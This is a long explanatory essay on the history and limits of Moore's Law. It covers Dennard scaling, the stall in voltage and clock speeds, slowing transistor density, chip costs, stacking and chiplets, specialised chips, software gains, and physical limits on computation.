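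The 18-month figure is less convincing as a measurement, because none of three estimates matches it. Moore's own graph of Intel processors showed performance doubling about every 20 months. Mollick's data give 30% growth a year, or doubling about every 32 months, and Tuomi's give a doubling time of more than three years. The three estimates cover different chips and periods, and Tuomi's includes cheap and low-power versions.

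The 18-month figure spread anyway, though people usually applied it to something other than performance. Intel's website stated in 2002 that Moore had predicted a doubling of transistors every 18 months. The chip industry's 2001 planning document gave the same definition, but its near-term forecasts for microprocessors assumed a doubling every three years. Over ten years, doubling every 18 months gives about hundredfold growth, while doubling every three years gives about tenfold.

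### Tuomi's case against the law

The 18-month figure is one example of Tuomi's complaint that people kept redefining Moore's Law and then cited its long record of success. In 1965 the law described the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, but by 1975 it described the number on the most complex chip available. Moore reasoned that these two numbers would be close, because the cost per component rises steeply once a chip has more components than the cheapest design, but they are different quantities. Later versions described the power of a processor, then of a whole computer, and finally the price of computing. Each change brought in things that Moore had not counted, such as software, disks and competition between sellers.

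Mollick adds that Robert Noyce, Moore's partner at Intel, published Moore's graph in two widely read magazine articles in 1977. Moore had labelled it as showing complex integrated circuits, but Noyce's label in *Science* referred only to circuit complexity, so readers could no longer tell that Moore had selected the chips.

Tuomi also tested the main versions against data. Transistor counts on Intel's microprocessors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, then every 33, and every 54 in the Pentium generations of the 1990s. After that they rose very quickly, largely because Intel had started to put memory on the same chip. Prices fit the popular version even worse. One study of desktop computers, which adjusted for improvements in quality, found that prices halved every 50 months between 1976 and 1989 and every 24 months in the late 1990s. Tuomi concluded that the law had never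 been valid. (Kurzweil later contested his reading.)

That conclusion is too strong for the two-year version, which described the growth in the number of transistors well over three decades. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, a nearly 19,000-fold increase. Doubling every two years would have produced about 52 million, which is too high by about a quarter. Doubling every 18 months would have produced some 1.5 billion. Tuomi is right that progress between those dates was irregular, and the added memory accounts for much of the final figure, so the rule was not reliable enough to plan for a particular year.

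His criticism is stronger against people who treat all the versions as one law. Intel's *Press Kit* now defines Moore's Law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost", a claim that data could refute. *Computer* magazine's *It's Time to Redefine Moore's Law Again* (2017) argues that the law cannot end and only takes different forms as the industry changes. No chip could count as evidence against a law defined this way, and forecasters would have nothing to extrapolate.

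### From forecast to target

Hardly anyone planned around Moore's prediction at first, and he told Mollick he doubted that anybody had paid attention to the 1975 version. Mollick argues that competition with Japan put pressure on companies to keep up the pace. In the past, when American companies were late with new memory chips, the whole generation arrived late. Around 1980, they tried to build too many new techniques into the 64-kilobit generation, while Japanese companies improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983, Japanese companies controlled three-quarters of the world DRAM market. The first companies to produce in volume could cut their costs and prices quickly, so a company that fell behind, even by attempting too much, lost its customers.

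The industry later wrote the pace into national roadmaps. A group from SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers, drew up the first in 1992, and a second followed in 1994. The roadmaps set out which line widths manufacturers should reach and when, so that the many suppliers of machines and materials could prepare for the same date. They allowed three years for each generation, which reduces line width to about 0.7 of its previous value and so doubles the number of components in a given area.

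Companies then beat the schedule. In the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), Bill Spencer of SEMATECH recounts that line widths reached 350 nanometres in 1995 and that the roadmap expected 250 in 1998, but companies got there in two years instead of three. Spencer had no clear explanation for the two-year cycle, except that a group of companies had discussed it and decided that it was possible and therefore desirable. Moore says that once everybody knew the three-year schedule, each company tried to get slightly ahead of it.

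The industry's shared schedule complicates the use of Moore's Law as evidence about other trends. From the 1980s onwards, thousands of engineers knew what pace they were expected to keep, and their employers spent whatever was needed to keep it. When a trend without such a schedule slows, no comparable effort restores it. Tuomi credits new markets, rather than the law, with driving progress. Calculators, personal computers and then the internet each appeared when chip makers needed buyers. The two explanations are compatible, because suppliers coordinated by a roadmap still need customers. A shared target also cannot explain the whole record, since annual doubling came before any roadmap.

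Keeping to the schedule became expensive. According to Moore, a typical production machine cost about $12,000 in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million, without processing many more wafers an hour. A new factory cost over $2 billion. The industry's revenue was also growing exponentially. It was 0.1% of world output in 1986 and was projected to reach 1% in about 2005 and 10% in 2025. At that rate, the industry would be the entire world economy by the middle of the century. Revenue growth therefore had to slow, and Moore expected money to limit progress at least as much as physics would.

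### Errors in both directions

One extrapolation from Moore's work went much too far. His 1975 paper noted that wafers had grown about as fast as chips and could be expected to keep growing. It predicted no future size, but a colleague later extended the trend to the year 2000 and got a wafer 57 inches across, which Moore showed on a slide in his 2003 lecture, *No Exponential Is Forever*. The largest wafers in use measured 300 millimetres, just under 12 inches, so the projected wafer had more than twenty times the area. Moore called the projection a bit tongue in cheek, but it shows that a steady trend may not continue. Larger wafers make chips cheaper, but they aren't needed to fit more components on a chip, so the number of components per chip kept rising as projected even though wafer size did not.

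Moore underestimated how fine the lines on a chip could get. In the 2003 lecture he recalled thinking that they could not get much finer than one micron, about two wavelengths of visible light, because manufacturers print chip patterns with light. When manufacturers switched to ultraviolet, he moved the limit to a quarter of a micron. By 2003 they were producing chips with 90-nanometre features, and experimental lines were about a quarter as wide as the wavelength of the light used to print them.

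Moore also calculated, around the time he helped found Intel in 1968, that insulating layers thinner than 100 nanometres would be too uneven to work. He assumed the atoms settled at random, but the insulator forms by a chemical reaction with the silicon, which produces an even layer. By 2003 the layers were a couple of nanometres thick.

In each of these cases, Moore had reasoned correctly about one way of making a chip, and engineers found another. The limit to cleverness that he identified in 1975 was harder to avoid because it concerned wasted space on the chip. Once that space has been used, no new method can recover more of it as long as components lie side by side on a flat surface.

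By 2003 Moore had become cautious about announcing limits. He told chip designers that no exponential lasts forever, but that their job was to delay "forever". He suspected that chips could not run on much less than one volt, though he admitted he had been wrong about many such limits before. The voltage limit mattered because Dennard scaling requires voltage to fall as transistors shrink. If voltage stopped falling, manufacturers could keep doubling the number of transistors and still lose much of the benefit.

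## Why smaller transistors stopped bringing the old gains

Until the early 2000s, shrinking a transistor also made it faster, and a chip with twice as many transistors needed no more electricity than its predecessor. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and five colleagues had explained why in 1974. Under their rule, known as Dennard scaling, a chip's power per unit of area stays constant if its voltage falls in proportion to transistor size. Around 2004 the voltage almost stopped falling. Transistors kept getting smaller and more numerous, but processors gained much less speed as a result.

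### Dennard scaling

A transistor is a switch that lets current through silicon or blocks it, depending on the voltage on its gate, an electrode separated from the silicon by a thin insulating layer. To pass on a signal, the transistor has to charge the wires and gates that follow it. The charge they take per volt is their capacitance, C. Each switching operation uses energy proportional to CV² and takes time proportional to CV/I, where V is the supply voltage and I is the current.

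Now divide every dimension of the transistor by k, including the thickness of the insulator, and divide the voltage by k as well. The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same and the transistor works as before. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by thickness, so it falls by k²/k = k. The current also falls by k, because the channel it flows through is narrower by that factor. The delay and the energy per switch become

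(C/k)(V/k) / (I/k) = (CV/I) / k

(C/k)(V/k)² = CV² / k³

With a delay k times shorter, the transistor can switch k times as often. Its power, which is the energy per switch times the switching rate, falls by a factor of k³/k = k². Since k² times as many transistors fit into the same area, the power density stays constant.

According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), the scaling factor k was typically 1.4 for each generation of chips. With each generation, the same area could hold twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, and so do 2.8 times as much switching with the same power. Over five generations, or ten years at the usual pace, switching would increase about 180 times.

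If the voltage instead stays fixed while everything else shrinks, the energy per switch falls only by a factor of k, because only the capacitance has changed. If the transistor still switches k times as often, it uses as much power as its larger predecessor, and the power density rises by a factor of k².

| | Voltage falls by k | Voltage fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | × k² | × k² |
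| Delay | ÷ k | ÷ k |
| Energy per switch | ÷ k³ | ÷ k |
| Power per transistor at full speed | ÷ k² | unchanged |
| Power density at full speed | unchanged | × k² |

At k = 1.4, the heat from each square millimetre doubles every generation, reaching 32 times the original level after five. No cooling system can keep up with that for long. With a fixed power budget, a designer could use only half the chip's area, with as many transistors as before, and run them 1.4 times as fast, or use the whole area and run twice as many transistors at 1/1.4 of the old speed. Either way, total switching rises by a factor of 1.4 per generation instead of 2.8, and by a factor of less than 6 over five generations instead of 180. The number of transistors on the chip still doubles each generation in both cases, so a graph of Moore's Law would not show the shortfall.

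### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. Below the threshold an energy barrier holds the electrons back, but it does so imperfectly, because electrons at any given temperature have a range of energies and a few always get over. This leakage current is roughly

I₀ · e^(−V_th / (αu))

where V_th is the threshold voltage and I₀ is a constant. The quantity u is the thermal energy of an electron expressed as a voltage, about 26 millivolts at room temperature, and α, typically about 1.3, measures how imperfectly the gate controls the barrier. In practice, as the National Research Council puts it, leakage grows about tenfold each time the threshold drops by 100 millivolts.

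When threshold voltages were around 800 millivolts, leakage was too small to matter. Halving the threshold multiplied leakage by about 10,000, but it was still small. From 400 millivolts, dividing the threshold by 1.4 once more lowers it by another 114 millivolts and makes leakage about 14 times larger. Leakage became a noticeable part of chip power with the 90-nanometre generation, which reached the market around 2004. This was hard to predict from earlier records of total power, much as the ceiling of a logistic curve is hard to estimate from early data. An engineer could predict it by calculating leakage separately.

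The supply voltage stalled when the threshold voltage did, because a transistor's speed depends on the gap between the two. Designers can trade one voltage against the other, and the compromise that uses the least power leaves leakage at roughly 30% of switching power. Supply voltages fell from 5 volts in the late 1980s to about 1.2 in 2004, which cut the factor V² in the energy of each switch 17-fold. Since then they have fallen only to about 0.7 or 0.8 volts. That cuts V² less than threefold, and it took twice as long as a forecaster in 2004 would have allowed. Moore suspected in 2003 that chips could not run on much less than one volt, and he was about right.

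The limit is a stubborn one because u depends on temperature and not on size. Refrigerating the chip would reduce it, but except perhaps in very large computing centres this costs more than it saves. Changing the material does not help much either. Nanotubes and graphene transistors also control current with an energy barrier, and a study that the National Research Council cites found that the best exotic material would improve matters by about a factor of two at the same power. (Landauer's limit, the theoretical minimum energy for erasing a bit, is far lower and had nothing to do with it.)

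The industry had escaped a similar crisis before. Chips of the early 1980s drew current even when they weren't computing anything, and one Hewlett-Packard processor was remarkable for using more than 7 watts. Manufacturers then moved to CMOS, a circuit style that draws power almost only while a signal is changing. CMOS gates were slower, but they cut the power needed for a computation more than 30-fold. Shalf and Leland (2015) point out in *Computing beyond Moore's Law* that this change gave the industry another two decades of scaling.

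In 2004 no technology was ready to replace silicon CMOS. In 2011 the National Research Council reviewed candidates including transistors that rely on quantum tunnelling, tiny mechanical relays and devices that use electron spin, and judged that any of them would need at least a decade to reach volume production. That forecast has held, and leading-edge processors still use silicon CMOS. The argument that a new technology will replace the old one was correct in the 1980s but failed twenty years later, because laboratories had a replacement ready only the first time.

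### The clock-speed plateau

Clock speeds had risen for two reasons. Transistors became faster, and designers divided each instruction into more and shorter steps, so that less work had to be done in each clock cycle. Engineers measure this by counting how many standard gate delays fit into one cycle. The count fell from 60–90 at the end of the 1980s to 12–25 by 2003 or 2004, which made clocks roughly four times faster than better transistors alone would have made them.

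This second source of faster clocks had a foreseeable limit, like the circuit cleverness that Moore saw running out. Each step has to do some useful work, and once steps were down to about a dozen gate delays, shortening them further brought little extra performance. Shortening the steps also made clocks speed up more than transistors did, which Dennard scaling does not allow. This is a large part of why processors grew hotter through the 1990s even as voltages fell. The two sources of faster clocks failed at about the same time, after sixteen years in which single-processor performance grew by more than 50% a year.

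The industry's own forecasters did not expect clock speeds to stall. The 2001 edition of the chip roadmap projected a clock speed of about 4.0 gigahertz (billion cycles a second) for 2004, 11.5 for 2010 and 28.8 for 2016. Intel reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004 with a Pentium 4, but in 2016 its fastest desktop processor ran at only 4.2, and even IBM's mainframe chips, which had costly cooling, were only a little above 5. Compared with Intel's chips, the forecast was too high by 5% after three years and by a factor of nearly seven after fifteen. The forecasters had the best access to the laboratories and a detailed plan for lithography, materials and design, but they assumed that designers would find a way to deal with the heat.

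The 2009 edition was much more cautious. It forecast that the clock speeds of the fastest single processors would at most double each decade for the foreseeable future, and the forecast has held. Desktop processors first reached 6 gigahertz in 2023, and only in short bursts.

The National Research Council was too pessimistic about cooling when it described 130 watts as the physical limit for an air-cooled processor. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses up to 700 watts, and manufacturers sell it in air-cooled servers. Larger heat sinks, stronger fans and customers willing to put up with the noise raised the limit more than fivefold. But that is little more than two doublings, and it does not restore the gains lost when voltage stopped falling as transistors shrank.

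Manufacturers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on each chip, because making a single core faster took disproportionately more power. Leaving aside improvements in manufacturing, the power used by Intel's designs from the i486 to the Pentium 4 rose as performance raised to the exponent 1.73, and the Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast as the i486 but used 23 times the power. By the same relation, a core at half the speed needs about 30% of the power, so three such cores do one and a half times the work of the fast one on 90% of its power.

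Using three simpler cores only helps if the software can split its work among them, which many programs can't do. The energy saving is also limited, because a core that is too simple loses speed faster than it saves energy. The National Research Council estimated the total energy saving from simpler cores at about a factor of ten.

### Transistor counts and density since 2010

None of this stopped Moore's Law as Moore had stated it. Growth in transistor numbers may also have slowed, but that depends on whether one counts transistors per chip or per square millimetre, and on which chips are included in the sample.

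Growth in density has clearly slowed. Logic density grew by about 50% a year from 1998 to 2010, doubling every 21 months, and has grown much more slowly since. These figures come from the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's account of the roadmap of imec, a Belgian research centre that develops chip technology with the major manufacturers.

The gaps between generations also widened. Intel introduced its 22-nanometre (nm) process in 2012 and its 14 nm process in 2014, but its 10 nm process did not reach volume production until 2019, about three years late. During that delay, Intel was overtaken by TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms. The gaps between TSMC's own generations then began to widen, with 7 nm in 2018, 5 nm in 2020, 3 nm around the start of 2023 and 2 nm at the end of 2025.

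*the pace of progress 4 years later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the densest chips on sale with Apple's M1 from 2020. TSMC's 3 nm processes had increased transistor density by only about 35% in five years, a doubling time of more than eleven years. The comparison makes progress look slower than it was, since the M1 was unusually dense for its time and no product made with the 2 nm process had yet appeared. According to the post, the evidence is compatible with both a slowdown and an ordinary lull before a new generation, though a slowdown is more likely.

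Memory has shrunk the least. Processors keep data nearby in SRAM, a fast memory that typically uses six transistors per bit and takes up a large share of the chip. TSMC's standard SRAM cell measured 0.021 square microns in both its 5 nm process and the main version of its 3 nm process. TSMC and Intel both claim 38 megabits per square millimetre for their newest generation, a gain of slightly under 20%. Slow progress in memory limits the density of the whole chip. If half of a chip is memory that does not shrink and the density of the other half doubles, the chip still needs three-quarters of its old area, and overall density rises by only a third.

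The evidence on the number of transistors per chip conflicts. Koomey (2026), who studies the energy use of computing, writes in *What's next for computing?* that "Moore's law is definitely slowing" and that data up to 2025 prove it. He compiled the data with colleagues at MIT. His graph compares the average transistor count of each year's processors from 1975 to 2025 with a line that doubles every two years. The full database, which also covers graphics processors, came out on 17 November 2026, while a commentary on the results was still in peer review (Koomey 2026, *MIT processor database just released*).

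The Stochastic Parrot's *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), an automated analysis of every microprocessor with a date and a transistor count in Wikipedia's list, found a doubling time of 2.12 years from 1970 to 2026 (95% confidence interval 2.05 to 2.20). Splitting the list at the median year gave a doubling time of 2.08 years for the earlier half and 2.44 years for the later half, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16).

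The test's failure to detect a change is weak evidence against a slowdown, because the later chips are so varied that R² drops from 0.88 in the first half to 0.35 in the second. Wikipedia's list of notable chips also probably overrepresents the largest ones, while an average over each year's processors includes ordinary ones. If the point estimates are right, the increase over ten years has fallen from 28-fold to 17-fold, so growth has slowed but is still exponential.

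Transistor counts can also keep rising when density doesn't, because manufacturers can use more silicon. Apple's M3 Ultra has 184 billion transistors because Apple joins two pieces of silicon in one package, so counting it as a single chip partly measures progress in packaging. Koomey's data come from specialists and deserve more weight than data collected automatically from Wikipedia, but density is the better test of whether transistors are still shrinking, and the slowdown in density is hard to dispute.

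### What "2 nm" means and what the roadmaps promise

The name of a manufacturing process once corresponded roughly to the size of the smallest feature on the chip. Names now label successive generations, and companies choose them largely for marketing. No dimension that sets the density of a 2 nm chip is close to 2 nanometres. The tightest wires in current processes, for example, repeat every 24 to 26 nanometres.

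Even specialists have been tempted to read process names such as "5 nm" as measurements. Shalf and Leland expected manufacturers to reach "5 nm technology" between 2022 and 2024. They thought important features would then be a dozen or fewer silicon atoms across, and flat chips would be close to their practical limit. TSMC reached a process of that name in 2020. Some parts of its transistors are only a few nanometres thick, but the spacing between transistors, which determines how many fit on a chip, was several times larger and could still shrink.

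TSMC, Samsung, Intel and imec set the expectations for the next generations of chips. TSMC plans processes called A16, A14, A13 and A12, where the A stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre. When it announced A14 in 2025, for production in 2028, it promised a little over 20% more logic density than its 2 nm process. Samsung is also developing successors to 2 nm. Intel's current process is 18A, and 14A will follow. TweakTown reports that a version of 18A called 18A-P will go into a family of server processors in 2027.

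The imec roadmap extends much further, with an A10 generation in about 2031, A7 in 2034, A5 in 2036, A3 in 2040, A2 in 2043 and a still smaller one in 2046. The average gap is three years. From A7 on, it relies on the complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), which stacks the two types of transistor in a CMOS circuit instead of placing them side by side, increasing density by up to 80%. Ruthenium, and later a more exotic compound, would replace copper wiring because very thin copper wires have too much electrical resistance.

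If process names were actual lengths, going from 2 nm to 0.2 nm would multiply transistor density by 100. By DonanımHaber's account, tighter wiring would multiply it by about 3.2, and adding stacked transistors and better layouts would bring the total to at most 10 to 12. Over the twenty years to 2046, a factor of 10 to 12 is one doubling about every six years.

Even the optimistic official forecasts no longer assume a doubling every two years. Their dates are also uncertain, especially the distant ones. A target for 2028 is based on equipment that engineers are already testing, whereas one for 2046 assumes that several unproven techniques will all work and that somebody will pay for them. Chip roadmaps have sometimes been too slow, as with the line widths of the 1990s, but the clock speeds forecast in 2001 show how wrong a fifteen-year projection can be.

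### The cost of the next generation

Money may turn out to be what limits further shrinking. Shalf and Leland were unsure whether physics or manufacturing cost would first stop progress in flat chips, and noted that companies adopt smaller features only when the investment pays off, even if the technique is already possible.

A leading-edge factory now costs roughly $20 billion, about ten times the figure Moore gave, and the newest lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML cost more than $350 million each. In 2025 TSMC said it planned to spend $165 billion in Arizona on six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. Sales have not grown to match. If industry revenue had followed the old trend Moore described, it would have reached 10% of world output in 2025, but chip sales in 2024 were about $630 billion, well under 1%.

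Few companies can spend on that scale. More than twenty had factories for the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, and now only three do: TSMC, Samsung and Intel. GlobalFoundries, an American manufacturer, gave up its 7 nm process in 2018 because it did not expect enough customers to justify the expense. Intel warned in July 2025 that it might pause or cancel its 14A process if it could not find a large outside customer. In the 1980s, a company that fell behind lost its market to several rivals that kept pace. With three left, the whole trend would slow if one of them decided to wait.

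Moore's original argument was about the cost per component, and the figures for that cost are the most disputed. The cost per transistor is the cost of a wafer divided by the number of transistors on it. If a new process raises transistor density by 35% but makes each wafer cost 50% more, each transistor costs 11% more.

The consultancy International Business Strategies argued that the cost per transistor would stop falling after the 28 nm generation, which dates from about 2011. Intel later said, in the mid-2010s, that its own cost per transistor was still falling. In 2023 Milind Shah of Google presented figures in which the cost of a given number of transistors had stayed roughly flat since the 28 nm generation.

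The cost estimates differ in what they measure. Intel calculated its own manufacturing cost, while a customer such as Google pays a price that includes the manufacturer's profit. The results also depend on how much memory the chip has and on what share of chips work. Nobody outside the manufacturers can check the underlying numbers. The steep decline in cost seems to have ended, since even the favourable estimates rely on density gains larger than the recent ones. By Moore's 1965 standard, putting more components on a chip without making each one cheaper would not have counted as progress.

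Research has become more expensive as well. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They treat growth as a product of two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" treats the growth of transistor density as a steady 35% a year and estimates the number of researchers by dividing the research spending of chip companies and their suppliers by the wage of a skilled worker. That number had risen 18-fold since the early 1970s. Since density had kept growing at the same rate, research productivity must have fallen by a factor of 18, or nearly 7% a year. The industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep transistor density doubling every two years. If the number of researchers had stayed at its early 1970s level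 and productivity had still fallen as far, density would now double about once every 36 years.

Each researcher now contributes a smaller percentage increase in transistors per chip than one did in 1971, although the absolute number added is vastly larger. In the model of research discussed earlier, where each researcher's rate of discovery changes as A^φ, the chip data imply a φ of about 0.8. Earlier progress therefore helps later progress, but not enough to keep the growth rate up without more researchers. The estimate counts all research spending by these companies, including work on products that had nothing to do with density. That could inflate the factor of 18, though it is unlikely to account for most of it.

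### Stacking, chiplets and new transistor shapes

People who think that Moore's Law continues in another form can point to new transistor designs in real products. Transistors with a raised fin, which Intel introduced with its 22 nm process, replaced planar ones, and stacks of thin sheets, each surrounded by the gate on all sides, are now replacing fins. These shapes save space, and a gate that wraps around the channel also controls the barrier better, which brings α in the leakage formula closer to its minimum of 1. Lowering α from 1.3 to 1 lets the threshold voltage fall by 23% at the same leakage. This explains some of the decline in voltage since 2004, but no further reduction can come from α once it reaches 1.

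Manufacturers can also make several small chips, called chiplets, and connect them in a package instead of making one large chip. In the simple yield model used earlier for Moore's cost argument, a chip with n components works with probability e^(−n/m). If n = m, 37% of the large chips work, but 78% of chips a quarter of that size do. If the manufacturer tests the small chips before joining them, more than twice as much of each wafer ends up in a product, even though the transistors are no better. Moore suggested in 1965 that it might be cheaper to build large systems from smaller parts in separate packages.

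Manufacturers also stack silicon vertically. Shivam describes the main methods in *Scaling to stacking, chipmakers look beyond Moore's Law to boost computing*. Intel's Foveros places chiplets on a base layer, so each can be made with whichever process suits it. TSMC can bond two whole wafers together, which allows far more connections between them, but a defect in either layer ruins the pair. If 80% of the chips on each wafer work, only 64% of the pairs do. In all these cases, the connections between layers are much sparser than those within a layer.

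A group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is building layers of circuits directly on top of one another. Ordinary silicon processing needs temperatures of up to 1,000°C, which would destroy the circuits underneath, so the group transfers silicon sheets about 10 nanometres thick and processes them below 200°C. It has built three layers with nearly all the devices working, though only at laboratory scale.

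Stacking can keep the number of transistors per package rising, but it doesn't ease the power problem. Two layers of the same transistors produce twice as much heat over the same footprint, and the lower one is harder to cool. Shalf and Leland name heat and defects as the main obstacles to stacking. Stacking suits memory best, because most memory cells are idle at any moment. It also lacks the cost advantage of shrinking, which gave more transistors for about the same amount of processing. A second layer that needs all the steps of the first costs about as much as the first.

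Chip area, one of the three sources of growth that Moore identified in 1975, also has a limit. The American company Cerebras already turns an entire wafer into a single processor for AI work, and a chip of that size cannot grow any further unless wafers do.

### Specialised chips and better software

A chip that does only one job can skip most of the work that uses energy in a general processor, such as fetching instructions and moving intermediate results in and out of memory. The National Research Council compared published designs from similar manufacturing generations and found that dedicated chips were roughly a thousand times as energy-efficient as general-purpose processors. In a more realistic example, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that a supercomputer for climate models would need 2.5 megawatts with custom chips and 179 megawatts with ordinary ones.

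A thousandfold gain from specialising a chip equals about ten doublings, but a designer can get it only once. After that, a specialised chip improves through better transistors and better design, like any other chip. Designing one cost $20 million to $50 million in 2011, which only a large market can repay. AI turned out to be such a market, and this is the main reason computing for AI improved much faster in the 2010s than clock speeds would suggest.

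Software may now be making chip design cheaper. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that changes its models proposed had reduced the circuit area of two main units in its first custom chip by about 13% and 10%, and that the chip maker AMD had seen improvements of up to 14% on a graphics processor. These are OpenAI's own figures. Cutting a unit's area by 13% raises its density by about 15%, which equals about five months of progress when density doubles every two years. The effect could become large if later models keep finding such savings, but each saving leaves less waste to remove.

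The biggest untapped source of speed is probably in ordinary programs. Charles Leiserson, Neil Thompson and five colleagues argued this in *There's plenty of room at the top* (2020), using the example of multiplying two square tables of numbers, each with 4,096 rows. A simple program in Python, a popular and convenient programming language, took about seven hours on a modern computer. The same method in C, a language closer to the machine, was 47 times as fast. Using all 18 of the computer's cores raised that to 366 times, and arranging the work so that data stayed in nearby memory raised it to more than 6,700. With the processor's special instructions for handling many numbers at once, the program finished in 0.41 seconds, about 60,000 times as fast as the original.

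That is nearly sixteen doublings without any change to the hardware. The example makes the gains from software look larger than usual, because the original program was about as slow as a reasonable program can be and this kind of multiplication splits unusually well into parts that can run at the same time. Much of the most important software had already been optimised in these ways. The paper describes future gains from software as "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic". Koomey also sees room for improvement in software, but adds that companies will have to change how they organise their work and make money to capture it. Programmers have to rewrite each program, and a faster way to multiply tables of numbers does not speed up a payroll system. Dennard scaling had made both kinds of program faster every two years without any work from their programmers.

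## How far computing and energy use are from physical limits

Better software, specialised chips and stacking can keep improving computing after transistors stop shrinking, but the laws of physics still limit every machine. Some of these limits are extremely far beyond what today's machines can do. The limits of a particular technology are usually much closer, and engineers can sometimes avoid them by designing the machine differently.

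In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, Markov (2014) advises looking for the assumptions behind any limit that gets in the way. He gives the example of Abbe's diffraction limit, a law of optics. Light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, focused by the best available lenses, can't make a spot smaller than about 69 nanometres. Chip makers nevertheless used this light to print finer patterns, partly by distorting the stencil so that the blurred image came out in the right shape. They didn't break the law, because it limits the sharpness of a spot rather than the fineness of a printed pattern. Markov also separates tight limits, which real machines come close to, from loose ones, which are too remote to affect design.

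### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat a computer must give off when it erases a bit. Erasing means setting the bit to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so two possible states become one. The fundamental laws of physics never merge two states in this way. As the physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the lost information has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules. This raises their entropy by at least k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, and at temperature T the heat that goes with it is

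E = kT ln 2

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, equal to Boltzmann's constant times the temperature times the natural logarithm of 2. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, this minimum is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012.

Landauer's minimum applies only to steps that lose information. John von Neumann had wrongly guessed in the 1950s that every logical step requires this much energy. The minimum also does not account for speed or reliability. A bit needs an energy barrier perhaps ten to a hundred times higher than the minimum to keep its value despite thermal noise.

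Landauer's minimum falls with temperature, but refrigeration takes at least as much energy as this saves. TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* describes recent work at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where physicists used a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconductor as a memory bit. They estimated that it could work at about five times Landauer's minimum at 4.2 kelvin. The figure comes partly from simulations, since the team did not measure an erasure, and one of the paper's three reviewers opposed the final version. It also excludes the energy used for cooling. Even a perfect refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4.2 kelvin to room temperature, which exactly cancels the saving from the lower temperature, and real refrigerators need far more.

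### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd asked how fast a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could possibly run. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change into a distinguishable state, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most

2E / πħ

operations a second. Splitting the energy among many processors makes each of them slower and leaves the total the same. For E, Lloyd took everything that one kilogram of matter contains, mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. The result is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

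This "ultimate laptop" would have to turn its whole mass into energy and keep perfect control of it. With all its memory in use, it would resemble a plasma at about 600 million kelvin. Correcting errors would mean erasing bits, which releases heat. Even at one error in ten billion operations, the machine would have to take in energy and shed heat at 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Lloyd also considered a computer that remains ordinary matter and stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. It could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second, though moving data in and out would be a serious difficulty.

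### The nearer limits of silicon chips

For the chips that companies actually make, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, built up an estimate from the parts. An operation uses energy to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them:

energy per operation = n·Q + n·c·L·V²

Here n is the number of transistors that switch, each with one wire to charge. Q is the energy per switch, c the capacitance of a centimetre of wire, L the length of each wire and V the voltage. They gave each a range of values that future engineers might reach. Q, for example, runs from about 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum, and n from 30 to 3,000 for an operation on 4-bit numbers. The lowest voltage in the range is 0.1 volts. Theory allows 36 millivolts, but they doubted that complex circuits could work reliably at that level.

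They then drew values at random from these ranges many times. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100 after adjusting for numerical precision. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the calculation gives little more than the order of magnitude.

This is a limit on a particular technology, since Ho and colleagues left out optical and analogue computing, chips that compute inside their memory, and carbon-nanotube wires. It still shows where the energy goes. Switching a logic gate can use as little as 10⁻¹⁶ joules, but sending one bit across a chip uses about 6,000 times as much, and the capacitance of a centimetre of wire hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Markov likewise regards wires as the main bottleneck. He reports that 50–80% of the gates in high-performance chips of the time were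 repeaters, which boost signals but do no calculation.

Wires also lead to one of the few tight limits that follow from basic physics. Signals travel at a finite speed, so if a calculation on a flat chip finishes in t steps, its result can depend only on processors within a distance proportional to t. The number of these processors is proportional to t², and each performs at most t steps, so the total work is at most proportional to t³. A calculation with 10¹² steps of work therefore takes at least about 10⁴ steps of time, the cube root, even with unlimited processors. In three dimensions the fourth root applies, which lowers the minimum to about 10³. Stacking processors would therefore give a limited speedup, and only if engineers could keep adding layers.

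### Computing without erasing

Landauer's minimum doesn't apply to a computer that never erases information. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, so the gate erases information about its inputs. The Toffoli gate avoids this by taking three bits, passing the first two through unchanged, and flipping the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Running the gate a second time restores the original values.

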